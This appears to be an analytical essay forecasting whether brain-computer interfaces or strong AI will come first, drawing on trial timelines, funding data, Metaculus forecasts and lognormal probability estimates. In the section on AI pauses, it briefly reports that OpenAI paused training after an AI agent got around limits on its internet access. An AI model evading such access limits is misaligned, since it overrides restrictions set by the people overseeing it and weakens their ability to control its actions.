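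One problem in decoding private thoughts may be harder to solve with AI. To train a decoder, researchers need recordings paired with the words the person was thinking at each moment. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, point out that collecting those words would itself require a mind-reading device. They instead recorded one person silently reading about 240,000 words over 49 hours. Their decoder did better than chance and kept improving as they added data. But removing the electrodes over the back of the head, near the visual areas, cut the word-level gain by about a third, so the decoder may have partly decoded the sight of the words.

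### The steps that AI cannot shorten much

There is much less evidence that AI is speeding up the design of implants and their materials. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that OpenAI will share research tools with Merge. These could matter a lot to Merge, which wants to replace electrodes with molecules, but so far sharing them is only a plan.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that neuroscience becomes slower and more expensive as it gets closer to human use. Researchers can study basic questions cheaply in flies and mice, whereas a trial in people can take many years. AI would probably help with these steps to very different degrees:

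| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing electrodes and materials | Simulating and ranking candidates | Making them and testing them in animals |
| Training a decoder | Reducing each user's calibration | Recording from enough people |
| Surgery | Planning and automating the operation | Operating on each patient, then healing |
| Follow-up | Spotting faults earlier | Waiting to see whether the implant lasts |
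| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | The regulator's decision |

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, speculated in an interview that clinical trials might take one year once AI could design better drugs. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. In a response to Teslo published by Asimov Press, one reader argued that AI could improve simulations and lab-grown organs, so we can learn little from today's slow trials about a world where AI has produced a century of scientific progress in a decade.

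Amodei's speculation partly applies to implants. Proving the benefit could be quick, because a patient can show within weeks that an implant lets them type. But showing that an implant is safe for ten years takes ten years, unless regulators accept a laboratory test or simulation as a substitute. They would need long-term results from patients to know whether to trust such a substitute.

Brain-computer interfaces seem likely to advance slowly in the near future, even with excellent AI. Neuralink's LINK trial should take each participant about 24 months, so even if AI helped cut the FDA's review to one month, approval would still be more than two years away.

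### If strong AI builds the interface

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argues that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific progress into 5 to 10 years, which would be 10 to 20 times the normal pace. He expects the results to include better cognition for healthy people. If an enhancement interface needed 50 more years of ordinary research, strong AI could finish that research in 2.5 to 5 years. If strong AI arrived in 2030, an advanced interface would then follow between about 2032 and 2035.

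Someone who predicts an advanced interface in 2035 for this reason is assuming that AI comes first and builds the interface. Shulman suggests that AGI might develop whole brain emulation instead, in which case AI would still come first, but the interface might never be needed.

AI could also help before it becomes strong AI. McCaleb's post *We have to Upgrade* lists this as a way to shorten the wait for enhancement. He estimated that enhancement would take 15 years of work and that people would lose control of AI in six years, so the work would have had to go two and a half times as fast from the start. METR's central estimate of the speed-up in AI development at Anthropic is 1.9 times, and researchers in that field can test many ideas on a computer the same day. Research that depends on surgery and healing seems unlikely to speed up more than that.

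If both fields sped up equally, strong AI and interfaces would both arrive sooner but in the same order. If AI research sped up more, interfaces would fall further behind even while improving faster than before. The main exception would be an AI that became excellent at biology and engineering but remained poor at something else strong AI requires, such as judging which projects are worthwhile. Enhancement through interfaces could then come first with that AI's help. This is possible, since current systems have uneven abilities, but the weakness would have to last for many years.

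### What brain recordings could do for AI

Progress in neurotechnology could also help AI. McCay (2026) says that he and Michael Bain call one version of this idea the "neural democratisation of AI". Better neurotechnology would produce more brain data, neuroscientists would use the data to build better models of the brain, and AI researchers would copy what the neuroscientists learned. The resulting AI would need fewer examples and less energy to learn, so more companies and countries could afford to build frontier systems.

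McCay says it is an open question whether neurotechnology will fundamentally advance AI. He gives the example of a 2026 workshop paper in which Short and colleagues used people's EEG patterns to adjust how much weight a language model gave to different words. McCay reports that this can improve the model's performance. The work is an early demonstration and is still far from making frontier AI cheaper.

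The amount of data is also a problem. The man in Card and colleagues' study produced 1.96 million words through his implant in nearly two years, according to *Brain-to-Language Decoding*. Large language models train on trillions of words. At his rate, 500,000 people with implants would need nearly two years to produce about one trillion. A brain recording contains information that the words leave out, so AI might need far fewer examples, but nobody has shown how many fewer.

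*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a proposal to use brain signals as a reward during AI training, so that a system would learn from people's inner responses to its actions. One version would measure well-being across much of humanity. Brain-computer interfaces would have to be in very wide use first, so this version could hardly help produce strong AI within the next few years.

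Understanding how the brain works might help AI sooner than collecting brain data would. Shulman pointed out that learning the algorithms of small pieces of the brain could let researchers build neuroscience-inspired AGI before anyone could emulate a particular person. If so, progress in neuroscience would speed up AI. Recent gains in AI have come from other methods, though, so AI progress does not seem to depend on advances in neuroscience.

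### Competition for customers

Many people imagine using a brain-computer interface to give instructions to a computer. The better AI becomes at carrying out instructions, the less time people spend giving them. Suppose someone dictates 100 words to an AI agent at 160 words a minute, which takes about 38 seconds, and the agent then works for two hours. An interface that sent the instruction instantly would save about 0.5% of the total time. Few people would have surgery to save that little time, and many might not want to wear a headband for it either.

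Voice assistants also work with earphones or glasses that people would buy anyway, and Meta's wristband lets people give commands silently. McConaghy expects glasses and similar products to prepare people for implants, but these products could just as easily satisfy the demand themselves.

OpenAI is more hopeful and sees brain-computer interfaces as an important way for people to interact more naturally with AI. This seems most plausible for things that are hard to put into words, such as a half-remembered tune or the way a movement should feel. If an interface could convey those, better AI would make it more valuable, because the AI could do more with what it received. Today's devices can't, so an interface sold soon would have to compete with speech.

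AI does, however, make a slow implant more useful to the patients who most need one. A paralysed person who can send only a few words a minute benefits greatly from software that can turn "order my usual groceries" into a finished order. AI therefore probably makes the medical endpoint easier to reach and the consumer endpoint harder to reach.

### Competition for money and engineers

Far more money goes into AI than into brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Rao (2026), in *2025 Neurotech Funding Snapshot*, counted 140 deals in 2025 worth $4.8 billion of private investment in neurotechnology, a category much wider than BCIs. According to figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects that year, about 85 times as much.

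Alexander estimates in *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders* that BCIs alone attracted $2 billion in investment over the two years to mid-2026. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in funding, including commitments, for 31 selected companies since 2011. Tom's Hardware put the four technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, or roughly $4.32 billion every two days. Not all of that is for AI, and a data centre is a different kind of investment from a share in a start-up, but no adjustment for these differences would bring the two fields' totals close.

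A few companies receive most of the funding for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Neurotech Reports' *funding outlook for neurotech startups moves to extremes* found that BCI companies took 76% of neurotechnology investment in a recent period but accounted for only 36% of the deals. Neuralink's $650 million round in 2025 was 32% of all the money in that dataset. In 2026, Science Corporation, which makes retinal implants, raised $230 million in March and $400 million in November. A small company with a good idea may therefore struggle to raise money even when total investment is high.

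It is less clear that AI is taking this money away from interfaces. Altman and Musk both lead AI companies and founded BCI companies, and OpenAI invested in Merge. Neuralink, the best-funded BCI company, also doesn't seem to be short of money. Its trials have grown slowly even since its largest funding round. More money might pay for more surgical robots and trials, but it would not make patients heal faster.

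Competition for engineers may matter more, since someone who can design a speech decoder can usually also work on language models. The former neuroscience student who replied to McCaleb had already moved to AI. There is little systematic evidence on how many people have moved in either direction.

### How long would AI have to stop?

Several AI laboratories paused some of their work in 2026, but pauses lasting weeks have probably made little difference to whether brain-computer interfaces or strong AI will be achieved first. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI, covering its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI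 said it would resume once it had more safeguards. METR still found very rapid progress at Anthropic in October.

Amodei called for a longer slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, industry coordination and international cooperation. President Trump said later that month that he would never "stifle" AI, and the accord that six technology companies signed with him is voluntary. Binding regulation could still come, especially after a serious accident.

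The former neuroscience student thought AGI would need to be delayed by about 20 years, partly to leave time for enhancement. They also thought extra effort would lengthen the delay more easily than it would shorten the research. The 2023 workshop participants also considered slowing AGI, but noted that people would have to cooperate against their own financial and personal incentives.

The table gives the minimum delay for each BCI endpoint under three dates for AI, each for a different event. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Metaculus forecasts the first general AI system in 2032, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century.

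| BCI endpoint | Assumed BCI date | Delay if AI is due in 2027 | If due in 2032 | If due in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, China | March 2026 | None | None | None |
| Medical, United States | 2030 to 2031 | 3 to 4 years | None | None |
| Consumer | About 2040 | 13 years | 8 years | None |
| Enhancement | About 2056 | 29 years | 24 years | 6 years |
| Merger | 2062 or later | 35 years or more | 30 years or more | 12 years or more |

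The American medical date allows time for LINK, the FDA's review and recruitment. The later dates have much weaker support. The consumer date comes from the 2019 prediction that non-invasive augmentation would be in field tests, or perhaps wearable products, by 2040, but a relaxation headband could reach a million people much sooner. The enhancement date comes from *Cause Area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which predicts that neurotechnologies now in clinical trials will have a large impact in one to five decades, with a mean of 30 years. A simple memory stimulator might arrive earlier. The merger date is based on the assumption that researchers need 300 million channels and can double the number of channels every two years, far faster than they have so far.

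None of these dates includes a large speedup from future AI. That is the right assumption for a long pause, because AI would also stop getting better at neuroscience. If continued AI progress would have cut the wait for enhancement from 30 years to 20, a pause would bring it back to 30.

A ban on training larger frontier models would barely affect research on speech decoders. Zhang and colleagues found that language models with about 1.5 billion parameters generally worked better than models with 7 billion when they had few recordings to learn from. Both sizes are tiny by current standards.

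A pause of three or four years could therefore put an approved American speech or movement implant ahead of a superhuman AI researcher, if the pause began before such an AI existed and every leading laboratory observed it. For enhancement and merger to come first, the pause would have to last decades, unless AI is already as far away as the institute's experts think. Governments would have to enforce it while chips and training methods kept getting cheaper. If Bain and McCay are right, progress in neurotechnology would make enforcement even harder, because more countries and companies could afford to violate the pause.

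## Which comes first under each pair of definitions?

Brain-computer interfaces have already come first if approval for patients in any one country is enough. AI will almost certainly come first if the interface has to join a person and a machine into one mind. For the pairs in between, the answer depends mostly on which AI forecast one accepts. The published forecasts also have such wide ranges that there is a lot of doubt about the order even when two medians are three years apart.

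### What forecasters expect of interfaces

Metaculus' question *When will the US FDA grant Neuralink permission to sell and implant* opened in August 2020, and its median forecast moved by little more than a year between early 2025 and mid-2026. Forecasts on the site's other questions about brain interfaces have moved more or come from very few people.

| Event | Forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | As of |
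|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA lets Neuralink sell implants to general consumers | January 2034 | June 2029 to August 2047 | 83 | February 2025 |
| The same | October 2034 | – | 86 | September 2025 |
| The same | February 2034 | August 2029 to January 2042 | 86 | November 2025 |
| The same | August 2033 | – | 90 | June 2026 |
| Elon Musk has a device implanted in his own brain | August 2036 | July 2030 to after 2040 | 169 | November 2025 |
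| Interfaces become as common as smartphones | April 2066 | January 2046 to 2094 | 5 | November 2025 |
| People can communicate by telepathy before 2050 | 80% | – | 13 | December 2024 |
| The same | 60% | – | 32 | November 2025 |
| The same | 43% | – | 37 | June 2026 |

The Neuralink forecast probably puts too much weight on early dates. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of permission by June 2029 and 50% by January 2034, which implies about a third by the end of 2030. That same month, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasters gave only a 6% chance that the FDA would approve an implant from any company for able-bodied people by that date. RAND's question is stricter because the approval must not restrict the device to specific medical purposes, but it also covers every company. The 6% figure fits the state of the trials much better, because Neuralink is unlikely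 to have approval even for patients before 2030. A market listed beside Manifold's *What Percent of The BCI Market Will Neuralink have in 2040?* gave a 25% chance of a mass-market Neuralink implant by 2030, which looks too high for the same reason.

Metaculus' *When will Elon Musk have any device, such as a brain-machine interface* (2019) has a later median than the consumer question and about twice as many forecasters. It is an imperfect measure of when healthy people will get implants, since Musk may never want one or may need one for a medical reason.

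There are fewer forecasts for devices that need no surgery. Traders on Manifold expect more than a million consumers to be using them by 2038, but very few people have traded in that market. Another Manifold market gives a 15% chance that ordinary shops will stock a cheap, portable, general-purpose device by 2030. *AI and Neurotechnology*, published in February 2025 by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, suggests that non-invasive products for turning thoughts into text could appear within ten years. It gives no probability, and its only source for the claim is a 2023 newspaper article.

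The smartphone forecast comes from only five people, so it deserves almost no weight. *Will humans be able to communicate via telepathy before 2050?* (exmateriae, 2024) shows how unstable a small crowd's forecast can be. When this Metaculus question had 13 forecasts, the median was 80% but the mean was only 59.6%, so a few people must have thought telepathy very unlikely. The later fall to 43% may be due as much to new forecasters as to new evidence.

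Forecasters have a short and mixed record on brain interfaces. On Jgalt's question about Neuralink's first human implant, the final median of 110 forecasters was 22 August 2024, about seven months after the operation. The crowd was also too cautious on Metaculus' *Will Bill Gates fund a brain-computer interface company before 2031?* (2021). It gave a 20% chance to this event, which happened, and scored worse than someone who had answered 50% throughout. Xela (2021) made the opposite mistake, giving a 70% chance that Neuralink would get permission for human trials within a year, when it took two. This last forecast is probably the most relevant to consumer implants, because it depended entirely on a regulator.

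### The grid

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first general AI system in November 2030. In June, their median forecast for the first general AI system had been February 2033.

The grid compares five BCI endpoints with four AI endpoints. "Contested" means serious forecasts disagree about the order or put the two events very close together. The grid leaves out the first working BCI in a person because that happened decades ago, before any of the AI endpoints.

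| BCI endpoint | Weakly general AI (about 2027) | AI that does AI research unaided (2027 or later) | AGI (2030 to after 2050) | Superintelligence (2030 or much later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, China (March 2026) | **Settled: BCI.** The AI tests were still open | **Settled: BCI.** People still direct the research | **Settled: BCI.** AI still fails at much professional work | **Settled: BCI.** No such system exists |
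| Medical, United States (2030 to 2031) | **AI first.** The tests are due about three years sooner | **Contested.** The early dates lean on one redacted study | **Contested.** Crowd says 2030, expert panel 2050 | **Contested.** The gap after AGI could be months or decades |
| Consumer (about 2038) | **AI first.** Only a quick headband craze could change this | **AI first.** AI has about ten years in hand | **Contested.** 2038 falls between the AI dates | **Contested.** A slow AGI would leave time |
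| Enhancement (about 2056, simple devices perhaps sooner) | **AI first.** No product has shown a robust gain | **AI first.** Trials alone would take years | **Contested.** A simple stimulator might beat 2050, though hardly 2030 | **Contested.** The same device would have longer |
| Merger (2062 or later) | **AI first.** The link needs about 18 doublings | **AI first.** The same gap in channels | **AI first.** Even fast channel growth is too slow for most dates | **AI first.** People would probably need its help to build the link |

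No open cell clearly favours interfaces.

The Chinese row rests on one approval, for the NEO implant. *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*, by the rival company Paradromics, objects to headlines that had China pulling ahead and calls the situation "more nuanced". But it gives the same date for the approval, and the medical endpoint doesn't depend on how advanced the device is. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from a US commission on biotechnology, also treats NEO as the first implantable BCI that any country has approved for commercial use.

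That row could still change, because there is a small chance that judges will one day decide that a system passed the four tests before March 2026. In the October forecast for weakly general AI, a quarter of the probability lay before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters must have thought a system had met the tests without anyone confirming it, or else had not updated their answers.

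To meet the endpoint in the American row, a company has to get the device approved and sell it. NSCEB notes that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, doesn't cover implantable BCIs. Coverage usually takes about a year after approval. A programme announced in April 2026 could cut that to two months, but NSCEB is still asking for BCIs to be explicitly included in it. Saving those ten months could affect which comes first, since the AI forecast is November 2030.

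The answer in the consumer row depends heavily on which devices people wear. NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* put the number of people with implants in the hundreds in May 2026. If there were 500 and the number doubled every year, it would pass a million in 2037, after 11 doublings. Neuralink hopes for mass adoption by 2031, and reaching a million by then would require the number to double every five or six months.

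Headbands could reach a million users much sooner. Policy Horizons Canada describes a growing market in EEG headbands for focus, sleep and meditation, with limited evidence that they work. Reaching a million would be harder with a device for giving commands, because 15% to 30% of BCI users can't control one accurately. Its maker would need roughly 1.2 to 1.4 million customers for a million to be able to use it.

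RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) finds that no BCI on sale has shown robust augmentation beyond normal human ability in real conditions. RAND's standard differs slightly from the enhancement endpoint, but a product that fails the first would very probably fail the second. The memory experiments in epilepsy patients are the main reason to leave the enhancement row undecided for the later AI dates.

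The superintelligence column is the least reliable. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the same site's date for the "first general AI system". These dates conflict because a superintelligent AI should already be general. The model-car test may explain part of the conflict. The two questions also had different groups of forecasters, one of 357 people and the other of about 1,900. The middle half of the forecasts for the gap runs from 8 months to nearly 10 years, so January 2030 is a very rough date.

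### One close pair in numbers

Take the most literal contest between two platform forecasts, Neuralink's permission to sell to general consumers (B) against the first general AI system (A). The chance that B comes first is:

**P(B before A) = the sum, over every year t, of P(B in year t) × P(A after year t)**

For each year, the formula multiplies the chance that permission arrives that year by the chance that AI has not yet arrived. This assumes the two dates are independent.

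The formula needs a probability for every year, but each forecast gives only three points. A lognormal curve can fill in the rest. It suits waiting times because it covers only positive values and has a long tail of late dates.

1. Measured from 26 October 2026, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile for AI are 1.42, 4.04 and 9.97 years away.
2. For Neuralink's permission they are 2.79, 7.30 and 15.22 years away. These come from November 2025, because the June 2026 update gives only a median.
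3. The spread of a lognormal curve is the natural logarithm of the upper quartile divided by the lower, divided by 1.35. That gives about 1.45 for AI and 1.26 for the interface.
4. The curves then give the chance of permission in each year and the chance that AI is still to come.

The table groups the years to save space. The third column is an average over each period, with more weight on years when permission is more likely.

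| Period, ending each October | Permission arrives in the period | AI is still to come | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2028 | 15% | 81% | 12% |
| 2028 to 2031 | 23% | 56% | 13% |
| 2031 to 2036 | 22% | 35% | 8% |
| 2036 to 2046 | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| After 2046 | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 38% |

So the interface has a 38% chance of coming first, although its median is more than three years later. That gap is small compared with the spreads. The middle half of the AI forecast covers eight and a half years, and the middle half of the interface forecast covers more than twelve, so the interface could come first in many cases where AI arrives late and permission for the interface comes early.

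If the median forecast for AI were two years earlier than the median for the interface and the spreads stayed the same, the interface would have a 43% chance of coming first. If the middle half of each forecast covered only one year, a two-year gap would reduce that chance to about 3%. In June 2026, the medians were six months apart, and the same method gives the interface a 48% chance.

But the first row, which supplies almost a third of the total, is hard to believe. Neuralink's pivotal trial in patients will probably still be running in October 2028, so the company has almost no chance of selling to healthy people by then. If permission can't come before October 2031, and the probability removed from earlier years is spread proportionally over later ones, then only the last three rows count and the interface's chance is 13 divided by 62, or 21%.

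That seems a better estimate than 38%, but it still gives about a one-in-five chance to an order that most people who compare the medians would rule out.

### Correlation and the chance of never

The two dates probably aren't independent. A war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips would delay AI and might delay implants, while better AI tools should speed up both. For two lognormal curves, a shortcut shows how much this matters. The chance that B comes first is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z, where

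**z = ln(4.04 ÷ 7.30) ÷ √(1.45² + 1.26² − 2 × r × 1.45 × 1.26)**

and r is the correlation between the logarithms of the two waiting times. With r at zero, z is −0.31 and the answer is again 38%.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that the interface comes first |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40% |
| 0 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 17% |

A positive correlation between the two dates makes the event with the earlier median more likely to come first. If whatever brings permission forward also brings AI forward, the interface will seldom arrive early when AI arrives late. A negative correlation, which could arise if AI companies hire away the interface engineers, moves the probability towards 50%. It can't move it past 50%, because the sign of z depends only on the medians.

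In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 23.1% chance that Neuralink would not get permission by the end of 2049, which includes the chance that it never will. The fitted curve puts this at about 18%. Treating all the probability after 2049 as "never" lowers the interface's chance of coming first by only about one percentage point, because AI would nearly always have arrived by then.

Adding a separate chance of never on top matters more:

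- If there is an extra 20% chance that the FDA never gives permission, the interface's chance falls to 0.8 × 38%, or 30%.
- If there is instead a 20% chance that AI never arrives, the interface wins all of those cases. Its chance rises to 0.8 × 38% + 20%, or 50%.
- With both, it is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and there is a 4% chance that neither ever happens.

The 20% for AI is the probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give to AGI not arriving this century. Someone who agrees with them and sees no special obstacle to consumer implants should think the two are about equally likely to come first, before correcting for the early dates that the trials rule out.

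### Which assumptions reverse the order

The sensitivity test starts from enhancement in about 2056, which is later than both main AI dates: November 2030 for the first general AI system and 2050 for the expert panel's AGI. Each row changes one assumption about interfaces and compares the resulting date with those two.

| Change | Against AI in November 2030 | Against AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None: enhancement in 2056 | AI first | AI first, by six years |
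| Count approval for patients in China | **Reverses** | **Reverses** |
| Count approval for patients in the United States, 2030 to 2031 | Nearly a tie | **Reverses** |
| Count a million consumers, 2038 | AI first | **Reverses** |
| Count merger, with channels doubling every two years (2062) | AI first | AI first |
| Count merger, with channels doubling every year (2044) | AI first | **Reverses** |
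| Count permission to sell to healthy people, granted at the same time as approval for patients | Nearly a tie | **Reverses** |
| Let neurotechnology advance 1.5 times as fast from now on (enhancement in 2046) | AI first | **Reverses** |
| Let AI speed up neurotechnology tenfold, but only after AGI | AI first | AI first |

Only the choice of endpoint clearly changes the answer if AI arrives in November 2030, but almost everything does if AGI takes until 2050. The panel's date for AGI assumes that it arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date would be roughly the same as the one for enhancement, 2056.

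**The AI date** is the assumption most likely to change soon, because it has already changed. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was April 2030 in February 2025, February 2033 in June 2026, and November 2030 four months later. American approval of an implant in 2030 or 2031 would come after AI if the April 2030 date were right and before it if the 2033 date were right. With the November 2030 date, the order is too close to call. Very little of that movement came from developments in implants.

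Faster growth in the number of channels matters only for merger and other forms of enhancement that need a wide link. To reach 300 million channels by November 2030, engineers would have to double the number about every 12 weeks. To get there by 2050, they would have to double it every 15 months, which is faster than Moore's law but at least imaginable.

Regulators could approve consumer implants for healthy people many years sooner if they accepted evidence from patients, but not before the patients' trial had finished. If the FDA permanently refused approval, it would weaken the case for an implant that enhances healthy users the most.

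AI would have to make the research about 7.5 times as fast, starting now, to bring enhancement forward from 2056 to November 2030. Bringing it forward to 2050 would only require the research to go 25% faster. METR's central estimate is that AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast, so 2050 looks possible with a similar speed-up, but November 2030 does not.

Forecasters seem to doubt that AGI would help as dramatically as Amodei hopes. On Metaculus, 92 people put the chance of mind uploading before AGI at 0.5%, and 85 put the chance of it happening by five years after AGI at 4.5%. Uploading a mind is much harder than building an interface, so these figures are compatible with a good interface in the 2030s, but they suggest that forecasters don't expect AGI to finish neuroscience in a few years.
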